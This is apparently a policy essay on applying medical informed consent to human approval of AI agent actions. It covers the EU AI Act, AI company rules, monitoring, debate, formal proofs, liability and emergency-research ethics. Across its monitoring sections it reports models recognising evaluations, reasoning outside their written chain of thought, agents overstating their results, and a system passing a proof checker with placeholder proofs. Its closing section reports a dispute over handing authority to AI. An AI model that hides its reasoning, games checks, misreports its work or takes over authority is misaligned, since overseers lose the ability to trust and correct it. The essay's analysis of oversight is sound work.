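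Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* notes that organisations using a high-risk system must choose overseers with competence, training and authority. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring capacity, but it concerns fitness for a job, so a well-trained engineer could meet it and still be unable to follow a particular plan.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A manager with twenty requests a day may rely too much on the agent even if its supplier has clearly warned against this.

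### Matching oversight to the action

After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, an international group of experts from AI companies, governments and universities set out ten principles for managing AI agents. One is to match human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. People might approve a dangerous step in advance but review safer ones later in batches. The Singapore government's framework recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible decisions, for unusual behaviour, and when an agent reaches a limit its user has set.

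The experts also want agents to earn more freedom by proving reliable. This differs from medicine, where a surgeon with a perfect record must still get every patient's consent. It makes more sense for a company, which can trust an agent with routine work much as it trusts an experienced employee. But a hundred successful small changes are poor evidence that an agent can be trusted to rewrite 40 stations. The principles cover agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not those that work as designed and pursue the wrong goals.

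People who see too many approval requests start approving them without looking. Anthropic found that experienced users let its agents proceed without approval more often, but also interrupted them more often. That may be a sensible way to supervise work that staff can correct afterwards, but it would not suit an action that does its harm before anyone can interrupt.

AI companies also write rules about when their models must ask for approval. Under the September 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, a model must work within an agreed scope of autonomy. The scope covers which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. The scope must also include a time limit, after which the model must stop unless a person renews its permission.

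Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, advises Claude to avoid needless delays by making its choices clear and reversible while it continues working. But it asks for special caution before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. It also advises Claude to try to raise concerns before starting a task, just as a surgeon with doubts about an operation should decline it rather than stop halfway through.

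Both companies also tell their models not to manipulate people. But these rules rely heavily on the model's judgment. An agent that does not recognise an action as destructive will not pause before taking it, and its manager may never learn that there was a decision to make.

### Which elements are missing

In the table below, "partly" includes proposals that name an element without providing a way to check it. The EU AI Act column covers related duties as well as Article 14.

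| Element | Singh | Apeiron and colleagues | Kadaboina | Surapani and colleagues | EU AI Act | Singapore principles | OpenAI and Anthropic rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Records | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Withdrawal or stopping | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Material risks | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
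| Alternatives | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Understanding | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Capacity | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Voluntariness | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Independent risk review | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |

A program can compare an action with a list of permissions, add a line to a log or stop on command without knowing anything about the person in charge. This is probably why scope, records and withdrawal are the best-developed parts of consent in AI agents, and hospitals rely on signatures for much the same reason.

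Even these elements have gaps. Surapani and colleagues found that permissions become hard to control once agents delegate to other agents, and withdrawing consent cannot undo what an agent has already done. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) describe a similar problem with personal data, whose influence is very hard to remove from a model after training.

These proposals address understanding more than the other weak elements, but mostly by making information clearer. None requires anyone to test whether the approver has understood a particular plan. Independent risk review is even less developed. The EU AI Act requires developers to assess the risks of high-risk systems, but for most uses listed in Annex III they may check their own compliance. Safety cases, where developers write them, also assess a model or system as a whole rather than each action it later proposes.

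Some of the missing elements would not require new software. In Apeiron and colleagues' model, a permission can depend on a condition, such as the user having uploaded a photo. The water company could give permission only if an independent panel has accepted the risk and the manager has passed a test on the plan. A program could then block the installation until both results arrived, provided the agent could not enter them itself. The company would still need people able to judge the risk and mark the test.

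## When the party asking for approval is the only one who understands

Few patients can judge an operation, but most can find reasons to rely on the surgeon. The surgeon has trained for years, holds a licence that a regulator can take away, and has done the operation many times. Colleagues would probably notice a blunder. The law requires the surgeon to put the patient's interests first and to pay for harm caused by carelessness. These facts give the patient grounds for believing what the surgeon says about her spine, though they are not evidence about the spine itself. The water company's manager needs similar grounds for believing the agent's figures of 8% and 1%.

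### The trust that consent relies on

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002) that people expected too much of informed consent, as if enough information could make trust unnecessary. Every description of an operation leaves something out, and a complete one would be useless to a patient. O'Neill thought consent should give patients reasonable assurance that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. Patients get that assurance more easily if they can ask for more information and change their minds.

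Neil Manson and O'Neill developed this view in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), where they described consent as a waiver. People normally have a claim against being cut open, and a patient who consents to surgery waives that claim for one purpose. She keeps her claims to competent and honest treatment, so a surgeon who operates drunk wrongs her even though she signed the consent form. Consent therefore presupposes that doctors have many other duties, and patients need evidence that doctors fulfil them.

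Institutions that are supposed to provide this evidence sometimes fail. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, the anaesthetist Stephen Bolsin began raising concerns in 1990 about how many children were dying after heart surgery, but the operations continued for years. A public inquiry later estimated that 30 to 35 more babies under one had died there between 1991 and 1995 than at a typical English unit. The surgeons were licensed and worked alongside colleagues, and the parents had consented. The case is still consistent with O'Neill's view, because she wanted people to base trust on evidence of trustworthiness, and the parents had not seen the unit's death rate.

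Even a patient with good reason to trust her surgeon has to consent, because only she knows what the result would mean for her life. A stiff hand, for example, could matter more to a violinist than to most other patients.

### Training, licences and track records

Surgeons must be licensed, which means that people who understand surgery have examined them. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is testing before release, but this isn't compulsory in the same way. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for dangerous behaviour, notes that several companies voluntarily give outside evaluators early access. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that AI progress has outpaced several practices for overseeing it. The institute hopes to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but does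 not seek to impose requirements.

Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that leading models can tell the two apart with high reliability. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can recognise a test without cheating on it. Medical students also know when they are sitting an exam, but their teachers watch them treat real patients for years as well.

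An agent's record on real work should therefore be better evidence than its test results, but that record may not carry over from one workplace to another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. With improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish for the machine. A supplier can also replace the model behind an agent overnight, while a surgeon's skills change slowly.

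The water company could still learn from a record that counted only real installations by the same version of the agent and took the results from gauges. It could also check the agent's estimates. Suppose the agent gave each of 100 earlier rewrites a 1% chance of failure, and five failed. If the estimates were right and the failures independent, five or more failures would happen only about once in 300 such sets, so the manager should treat the agent's "1%" as too low. The manager can make this check without understanding the code, but needs many similar proposals with visible results. The laboratory director's agent cannot have these for a kind of training nobody has tried.

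### Colleagues who can see what is happening

Bolsin knew about the deaths because he worked beside the surgeons. People who oversee AI agents depend on monitoring. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Much of the evidence comes from the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering or acting.

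*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode unless developers acted. Seven months later, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some had weakened faster than expected.

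One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down its working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 points out that the institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

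OpenAI's assessment of models' written reasoning changed within the year. In March, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' poor control over this reasoning as reassuring. In November, Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase this control, and that better base models could do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI concluded that models would become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they became more intelligent.

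These abilities measure monitorability imperfectly, since a model that can reason without writing may still write its reasoning down. AISI continues to find monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But the agent's 1% figure may depend on a calculation that is missing from its written reasoning.

Researchers can also try to read a model's internal states. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this by training two copies of a model together. The first copy turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the internal state, but training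 doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. Even so, the method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without saying so, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete explanation of neural networks, but now concentrates on uses like this. Lindsey (2026) gives the expected decline of written reasoning as one reason for the change in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move a year earlier, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. An alarm would be a good reason to stop the pumping installation, but the absence of one would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

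Without good monitoring, the manager has to rely more on the agent's own account. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of how well agents do research and report on it. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and the agents' write-ups overstated their results, as human researchers' write-ups also do. Epoch AI could check the write-ups against a measured result, which a manager who has only the write-up can't do.

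### Whether any human could check

A manager may be unable to follow new control software that a specialist engineer might understand after three weeks of work. This is a gap in degree, because some human could check the proposal. In a gap in kind, no human could check it, however much time and training they had. The gap between patient and surgeon is always one of degree, because another surgeon could check the proposal.

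An agent may be much better than people at finding an answer, yet people may still be able to understand and check it. *Automation Without Understanding* describes how an OpenAI model used methods from a distant branch of mathematics to disprove a geometry conjecture made by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 1946. People had failed to find a disproof for eighty years, but on the day of the announcement, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and explained it in more familiar terms. A company should therefore not assume that people cannot check an agent's plan just because they could not have thought of it.

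Checking does require the right concepts. The same essay describes a small neural network that researchers trained to do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The researchers worked out that the network did addition as rotation around a circle. They could recognise this because they already knew the mathematics, and a network using mathematics unknown to humans would have been much harder to understand.

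The gap in understanding can also widen because people get worse at checking. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review evidence that long use of automation weakens the skills overseers need. In one study they cite, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. If the water company relies on its agent for several years, it may no longer have an engineer who can check the code in three weeks.

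To prevent this, the company could have engineers fully check one proposal in ten, chosen at random after the agent submits it. The engineers would stay in practice, and the agent could not know which proposals they would check. If it misdescribed 22 proposals, the engineers would have a 90% chance of checking at least one of them. This would be a reasonable way to supervise routine work, but it would be inadequate if the first misdescribed proposal could cut off the city's water.

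### A second opinion from another AI

The company could ask a different AI system to review the rewrite. AISI describes a similar practice, using one leading AI agent to monitor another, as typical. The second review helps less if the two systems tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each system misses 10% of dangerous faults. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 1% of the faults. If the second system misses 60% of the faults that the first one missed, both will miss 6%.

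Language models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Surgeons who trained from the same textbooks also share mistakes, but what happens to the patient at least gives a third surgeon evidence of the error. If people can't understand what an AI understands, nobody might recognise its mistake even afterwards.

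Debate is a more structured kind of second opinion. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a less capable judge decides which has the better argument. Each debater challenges specific steps in the other's case until they have narrowed the dispute to a claim small enough for the judge to check. If the agent says that no fault can spread between stations, its opponent might point to a single command that all 40 stations execute, which an engineer could check without reading the rest of the code.

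In the mathematical model behind the proposal, a judge with limited time who reads one argument can settle problems in the class NP, whose correct answers have short proofs that are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle every problem in PSPACE, which contains NP and which most computer scientists believe is much larger.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models argued about a story that only they could read, and human judges chose between their answers. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. This is encouraging for cases where the person approving knows less than the party asking but could understand the same material. The debaters could support their claims with verified quotations, and anybody could have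 understood the story by reading it.

Real debaters may not be perfect. Beth Barnes and Christiano warned in 2020 that a dishonest debater could make an argument so large that an honest opponent would know it contained a mistake but be unable to find it. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate in which an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent, provided the argument does not depend too heavily on small changes in its parts. This would make debate fairer, but the judge must still be able to evaluate the final claim. If the laboratory's debaters end up disputing whether the new model's goals have the property nobody has a concept for, the director can only guess who is right.

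### Proofs that a machine can check

A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. People can rely on a checked proof even if it is a million lines long and comes from an agent nobody trusts, because its reliability depends on the checker rather than the author. *Automation Without Understanding* recommends requiring AI systems to put the claims behind serious decisions in a form that a proof checker can test, so that people don't have to rely on a persuasive explanation. Patients can't get this kind of assurance, because no surgeon can prove that an operation will succeed.

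This method suits some facts about the pumping software well. The agent might prove that the software never runs a pump above its pressure limit, or that an operator's stop command always overrides all others. The manager could understand both guarantees without following either proof, so formal proof can give the manager material information even when no human could read the code.

But a proof establishes only its exact statement. The stop command may be useless if the cable is broken, and a proof that the software limits the pressure assumes that the sensors are right. In an example from the essay, one team had an automated system formalize the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, and the system filled gaps in the mathematical library with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. Another team completed the task by assuming two deep results without proof. This was legitimate because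 the team stated the assumptions openly, but a reader who saw only "verified" could have missed them. The water company would need an engineer to compare the proof's definitions and assumptions with the actual stations.

The 8% saving is harder to prove because it depends on the weather and on how much water people use. The laboratory director has a worse problem, because "the new model will still care about people" has no accepted formal definition, and a proof of some simpler statement might leave out what the director was worried about.

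### Loyalty and liability

Doctors must put their patients' interests ahead of their own, and the law requires them to disclose conflicts of interest. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor had removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukaemia and used his cells to develop a valuable cell line. The Supreme Court of California held that a doctor seeking consent must disclose any research or financial interest that might affect his medical judgment. Under a similar rule, the agent's supplier would have to disclose to the water company that it profits from the data the rewrite sends back.

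Lawmakers could impose a duty of loyalty on suppliers, forbidding them to design agents that favour the supplier over the customer. This would address the familiar case of a supplier gaining by misleading the customer, but not an agent that pursues something neither of them wants. A supplier could also train the agent itself to act as a loyal representative, and *Law Informs Code* drew on legal standards for this purpose. But the company would then need evidence that the training had worked, and would again have to rely on tests and monitoring.

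Liability gives a surgeon a personal reason to be careful. An AI agent has no savings or licence to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the companies behind it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the duties the EU AI Act places on those who build and use AI systems fit agents badly because responsibility is shared among many parties. Proving carelessness may also be difficult. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems people cannot monitor undermine accountability.

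Strict liability would avoid part of this problem, since the supplier would have to pay for a supply failure caused by its agent even if nobody could prove carelessness. A court can see that the taps are dry without understanding the software. The supplier, and any insurer covering it, would have a reason to investigate the 1% before the installation. This works less well for harms that are larger than the supplier can pay for or that nobody can trace to the agent.

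### Approving the action or relying on the agent

Some of these safeguards give the manager facts about the rewrite to weigh, which restores a condition for consent. Others give the manager reasons to rely on the agent but no better understanding of the rewrite. Surgery patients depend on both kinds of help, but they can usually understand the result they are agreeing to.

| Safeguard | When some human could check | When no human could | Effect on consent |
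|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion from another AI | Can direct an engineer to a fault | May repeat the agent's mistake without anyone noticing | Restores it only if the manager learns something they can confirm |
| Debate | Can reduce a long argument to a claim the judge can check | Fails if the final claim is also beyond the judge | Restores it when the dispute ends in a fact the manager can weigh |
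| Formal proof | Guarantees a stated property | Still works if people can state the property and check its assumptions | Restores it for that property |
| Track record | Shows how often similar plans worked | Still works for repeated actions with visible results | Replaces it with verified trust |
| Loyalty and liability | Give the supplier reasons to be careful and honest | Still work if courts can see the harm and its cause | Replace it with verified trust |

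Verified trust can be a good basis for a decision, as when people board aircraft without consenting to the design of the wings. But the company should describe the decision accurately. If the manager approves a rewrite because the agent's last 200 worked, the manager is relying on the agent for that type of work and has not made an informed judgment about this rewrite. The company should limit that reliance to similar work and withdraw it when the supplier changes the model or the agent's record gets worse.

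The manager should also not be answerable for things they could not have known. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that overseers need enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do so. Without these, people can appear to be in control, and be held responsible, when they have no power to prevent harm. The researchers recommend dividing the work among people who watch individual outputs, people who study the system's performance over time, and people who enforce the rules. A manager who approves the rewrite based on its record should not be the only person checking whether that record is accurate.

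The laboratory director has little help in judging the new training method. It has no track record, its most important effect has no formal definition, and the other AI systems available for a second opinion may share the agent's mistakes. Approving the method might be an excellent decision if the agent is honest and competent, but the director has no good way to check that. An approval would therefore be neither informed consent nor verified trust.

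## When the risk falls on people who were not asked

Suppose the water company's manager had every reason to believe the agent's figures of 8% and 1%. The manager could then make an informed decision about the rewrite, but nearly all the danger would still fall on the 200,000 people who depend on the pumping stations for water, and nobody has asked them. A patient who accepts a 1% risk of paralysis, by contrast, is accepting a risk to her own body.

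### Whose claims consent can waive

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes medical consent as a person permitting someone else to do something to her. If consent is a waiver, as Manson and O'Neill argued, a patient can waive only her own claims. Other people's claims also weaken her control over her own treatment. Even if she fully understands a kidney transplant and wants the next available kidney, the people ahead of her on the waiting list keep their places.

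This limit leads to an argument about approving AI actions:

1. Consent removes only the consenting person's own complaint.
2. Many AI actions endanger people other than the principal who approves them.
3. The principal's approval leaves those people's complaints intact.
4. The approval is therefore an exercise of authority over them, and needs a justification other than consent.

A manager who lives in the city could consent only for themselves, not for the rest of the 200,000 people. Most of the others had no other water supplier to choose, which weakens any claim by the company that they agreed when they became customers. The people at risk also include children, hospital patients and tenants who never signed anything.

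A better objection is that people endanger each other all the time without asking. Someone who drives to work puts every pedestrian on the route at slight risk, and nobody thinks the driver needs their permission. This is a good reason to doubt that every risk requires consent, but the driver's willingness to take the risk still doesn't count as the pedestrians' consent. Driving is acceptable because the risk is small, everyone may drive under the same rules, and most people gain from living in a place with cars.

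The rewrite does worse by that standard. A day-long failure that does $20 million of harm costs each resident $100 on average, so a 1% chance of one has an expected cost of $1 each. The energy saving of $400,000 a year is worth $2 per resident. Residents might reasonably think this a fair bargain if the company lowers their bills, but if it keeps the money, they bear the risk and get nothing in return. The average also understates the harm to some people, such as a patient on home dialysis, who needs a great deal of clean water and could be in danger within a day or two.

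Asking everyone would not solve the problem. If each resident had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of refusing, the chance that all 200,000 would agree is about two in a billion. Giving each resident a veto would also block urgent repairs, while the old software may fail too. Somebody has to decide for the whole city. Medicine already has several ways of deciding for people who have not consented.

### Parents and bystanders

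A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a transfusion and die, but courts regularly order transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), a case about a child selling religious magazines, the US Supreme Court wrote that parents may be free to become martyrs themselves but not to make martyrs of their children. Parents decide within a limit set by the child's best interests. American research rules call the parents' agreement "permission" rather than "consent", and the child's own agreement "assent". A study that offers the child no benefit may usually carry only slightly more than minimal risk, even if the parents would accept more.

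This works fairly well when one choice would plainly save the child. It gives less guidance when reasonable people disagree about what is best, and then the parents usually decide. We trust them because they tend to love the child, know the child well and live with the results. Surrogates for adults who can't make their own decisions are often relatives for similar reasons. The manager, by contrast, has never met most of the residents and could earn a bonus from the energy savings.

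Research has weaker protection for bystanders, the people outside a study whom it could harm. The Common Rule requires review boards to weigh the risks to participants but does not explicitly require them to weigh risks to anyone else, though a careful board can still do so. In 2017 an ethics panel advising the US National Institutes of Health concluded that researchers should not yet deliberately infect volunteers with Zika, partly because the volunteers might infect sexual partners and harm a fetus.

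When such studies do go ahead, researchers rely on precautions such as isolation and contraception instead of the bystanders' consent. These precautions often depend on participants to follow them. In Jesse Gelsinger's trial, the consent form left out the instruction not to donate blood, sperm or eggs, and the people that instruction would have protected could not have noticed the omission.

### Decisions for a whole population

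Governments change speed limits without asking each driver, although the change may kill or save more people than any surgeon will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this seems acceptable even when the new rule is an experiment. It also compares laws against smoking in bars with a doctor who mocks a patient's smell to make him quit smoking. Many people accept a law that makes smoking more shameful, but most would condemn the doctor for using the same kind of pressure.

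One explanation is that a legislature has authority the doctor lacks. Voters can remove its members, courts can strike down its laws, and opponents can campaign in the open. These checks don't guarantee a good decision, and a majority can still impose risks on a minority. Adding fluoride to drinking water is a close parallel to the rewrite, because people who share a water supply cannot each have what they want. Public bodies usually make that decision, and although people have argued about it for decades, residents can at least take part in the argument.

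The Encyclopedia's discussion of research on anonymised health records fits AI even better. The main danger is a security breach, which few patients could assess, so asking each of them for consent would protect nobody. The Encyclopedia instead suggests legal and technical safeguards, with a democratic decision about whatever risk remains. The residents are in much the same position, since they understand the pumping software no better than the manager does.

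### Emergency research

Doctors can't ask an unconscious patient to join a trial of treatments for severe bleeding. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) created a "narrow exception" to the consent requirement for such research. The current text of the rule is in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* (21 CFR 50.24). Patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, be unable to consent, and have too little time for anyone to reach a legal representative. The trial must also offer them a prospect of direct benefit at a reasonable risk.

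Researchers then have to consult representatives of the communities where they will run the trial. They must publish the trial's plans, risks and expected benefits beforehand and its results afterwards. An independent committee monitors the data. While the treatment could still work, researchers try to reach a representative who can consent or, failing that, a relative who can object. They must tell patients or their families about the enrolment as soon as feasible, and patients or their families can end it at any time.

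Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* explains the exception by saying that "in essence the community 'consents'", but the evidence is against this. If it were right, a company could get residents' consent by holding meetings and buying advertisements.

*Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) collected surveys of 42,448 people from 27 trials.

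| Question | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| Would you accept this trial in your community? | 86.5% |
| Would you be willing to be enrolled yourself? | 73.0% |
| Would you be willing for a relative to be enrolled? | 68.6% |
| Do you approve of enrolling people without consent in principle? | 58.4% |

Different surveys asked different questions, so their results are not strictly comparable. Still, a researcher who asked only about the community would report much more support than one who asked about the principle. The FDA has never said how much approval is enough. The surveys also missed many of the people most likely to end up in a trial. Black people made up 29.3% of American trial participants whose race was known, but only 16.7% of those surveyed in the United States. Groups with more Black or male respondents approved less often.

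News of a trial may not reach its participants. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* (Campwala, Guyette and colleagues, 2020) reports 93 interviews with patients and relatives from a trial that gave plasma to badly injured patients in air ambulances. People could have opted out by requesting a bracelet beforehand and wearing it. Nobody interviewed had heard of the trial through the consultation or known about the bracelets, and eight said they would have opted out.

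Yet 90.3% were glad that they or their relative had taken part. This somewhat supports the researchers' judgment, though the interviews covered only 70 of the 169 enrolments at that hospital and very few of the deaths. Approval also depended on the outcome. Before hearing the results, 81.7% agreed with enrolling people in this trial without consent. The figure rose to 84.9% when they learned that plasma had saved lives, and fell to 72.0% when the interviewer asked them to imagine that it had not. Similarly, if residents were content after a year of uninterrupted water, the company would learn little from this about whether its manager had been entitled to take the risk.

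More recent consultation has been more thorough. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of two common sedatives in 2,365 patients. Staff surveyed 789 people in hospital waiting rooms, held meetings that drew over 200 more, and ran advertisements that were viewed 1.2 million times. Each site spent about $18,822 and 139 hours of staff time. In response to the meetings, the researchers rewrote documents for patients and changed how staff approached patients. They report that 92% of those surveyed "agreed with or were indifferent to" the lack of consent. That figure includes indifferent people, who had not agreed, although indifference is a reasonable finding for a consultation.

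Consultation therefore seems useful for finding objections and making researchers answer for their plans, but it does not produce consent. Even that use depends on the researchers, because they do not have to show that the consultation succeeded, as the review *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* points out. Ethicists also have not settled what justifies such trials. *The role of the enrolling clinician in emergency research* quotes a 2010 assessment that no ethical justification was widely accepted.

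A strict rule also does little if researchers can avoid it. In *The Hennepin Healthcare Forced Ketamine Studies, Excited Delirium, and Police Violence*, Elliott and Wilson (2025) describe two studies in Minneapolis in which paramedics injected agitated people with sedatives. The investigators relied on a waiver for minimal-risk research instead of the emergency exception, and the hospital's review board approved the studies through its faster procedure. In the first study, nearly 40% of those who received ketamine needed a breathing tube, almost ten times the rate with the other drug. The hospital suspended the second study in 2018 after newspaper reports caused a public outcry.

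A waiver of consent can also outlast the emergency that justified it. Stonecipher (2007), in *Waiver of Consent in Medical Procedure Research*, discusses PolyHeme, a blood substitute that ambulance crews gave to patients in shock from bleeding. Doctors continued it for 12 hours after the patients reached hospital. The claim that existing treatment was unsatisfactory is plausible in an ambulance that carries no blood, but much weaker in a hospital with plenty.

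### Where the manager's authority could come from

The emergency rule can be applied to the rewrite in two situations. In the first, the company wants to save energy. In the second, attackers have broken into the network, and keeping the old software carries a 30% chance of a long supply failure.

| Condition for acting without consent | Rewrite to save energy | Rewrite during an attack |
|---|---|---|
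| The existing options are unsatisfactory | No, the old software works | Yes, unless staff can safely run the pumps by hand |
| There is too little time to ask | No, the company can wait for months | Yes |
| The people at risk stand to benefit | Only if their bills fall | Yes, if the rewrite cuts their risk from 30% to 1% |
| The community hears about it beforehand | Easy to arrange | Only through an emergency plan published in advance |
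| Each person can leave | No, the pipes are shared | No |

The company clearly can't use the justification for emergency research to defend the energy saving. That justification comes much closer to applying to the attack, provided someone other than the agent confirms the attack and the manager's special powers end when the attack ends.

The manager needs ordinary public authority to approve the energy saving. A regulator or elected council could decide how much risk to the supply the company may take to save money, and how it must share the gains. The manager could then approve any plan within that limit. An independent risk review would check that a plan stays within the limit, but its experts have no more right than the manager to decide how much risk residents should bear.

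Residents also need a way to challenge decisions that affect them. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that overseeing agents requires understanding, the power to intervene, and procedures for escalating, contesting and remedying decisions. A manager could understand the plan and be able to stop it, but a resident on dialysis might still have nobody to complain to. The company could name an official who can pause an installation when residents object, and publish the reasons for resuming it.

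### Refusing, reversing and repeating

Medical rules also assume that a refusal mostly affects the patient. She keeps an illness that her doctor can describe, and her refusal gives other patients no new reason to accept treatment. Refusing an AI action may leave a security hole open, which also endangers the residents. If the laboratory director turns down the new training method, a rival may adopt it and take the lead, so each laboratory might approve a risk that all of them would rather avoid. This pressure doesn't make the director's approval involuntary in the usual sense, since nobody has made a threat. But the people at risk gain little from a race between laboratories, and a rule that binds every laboratory would protect them more than giving the director better information would.

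Unlike a person who has sold a car, a patient can normally withdraw consent and stop a treatment, and some bioethicists think trial participants cannot sign away their right to leave. Some medical procedures, such as amputating a foot, are irreversible, but the patient chose that loss for herself. When an AI agent releases a model's weights or destroys the only copy of a city's records, the people affected can neither refuse beforehand nor withdraw afterwards.

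The ability to change course matters even more when people delegate a whole class of decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish delegation from permanent disempowerment, in which people have lost any realistic way to take decisions back. A council that lets an agent run the pumps keeps its authority as long as it can replace the agent. If nobody remembers how to run the pumps without the agent, the council has only a formal right to replace it. Councillors who let this happen also decide for future residents, who will have had no say.

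Patients make few serious medical decisions, while a manager may approve agents' actions all day. Suppose the manager approves 20 a day for 250 days a year, and each carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a long supply failure. The risk from each request looks negligible, but the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39%, and the same residents bear the risk each time. People who consented to or approved one action at a time, however carefully, would never see that total. The regulator would have to limit the total risk for the year, and the company would have to subtract the risk of each approved action from that limit.

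### The dispute of November 2026

A dispute over who may hand decisions to AI became public in late November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also quoted him as saying that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

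Leaders of rival companies took the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". His colleague Dean Ball had already criticised what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people share this consensus because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

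Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

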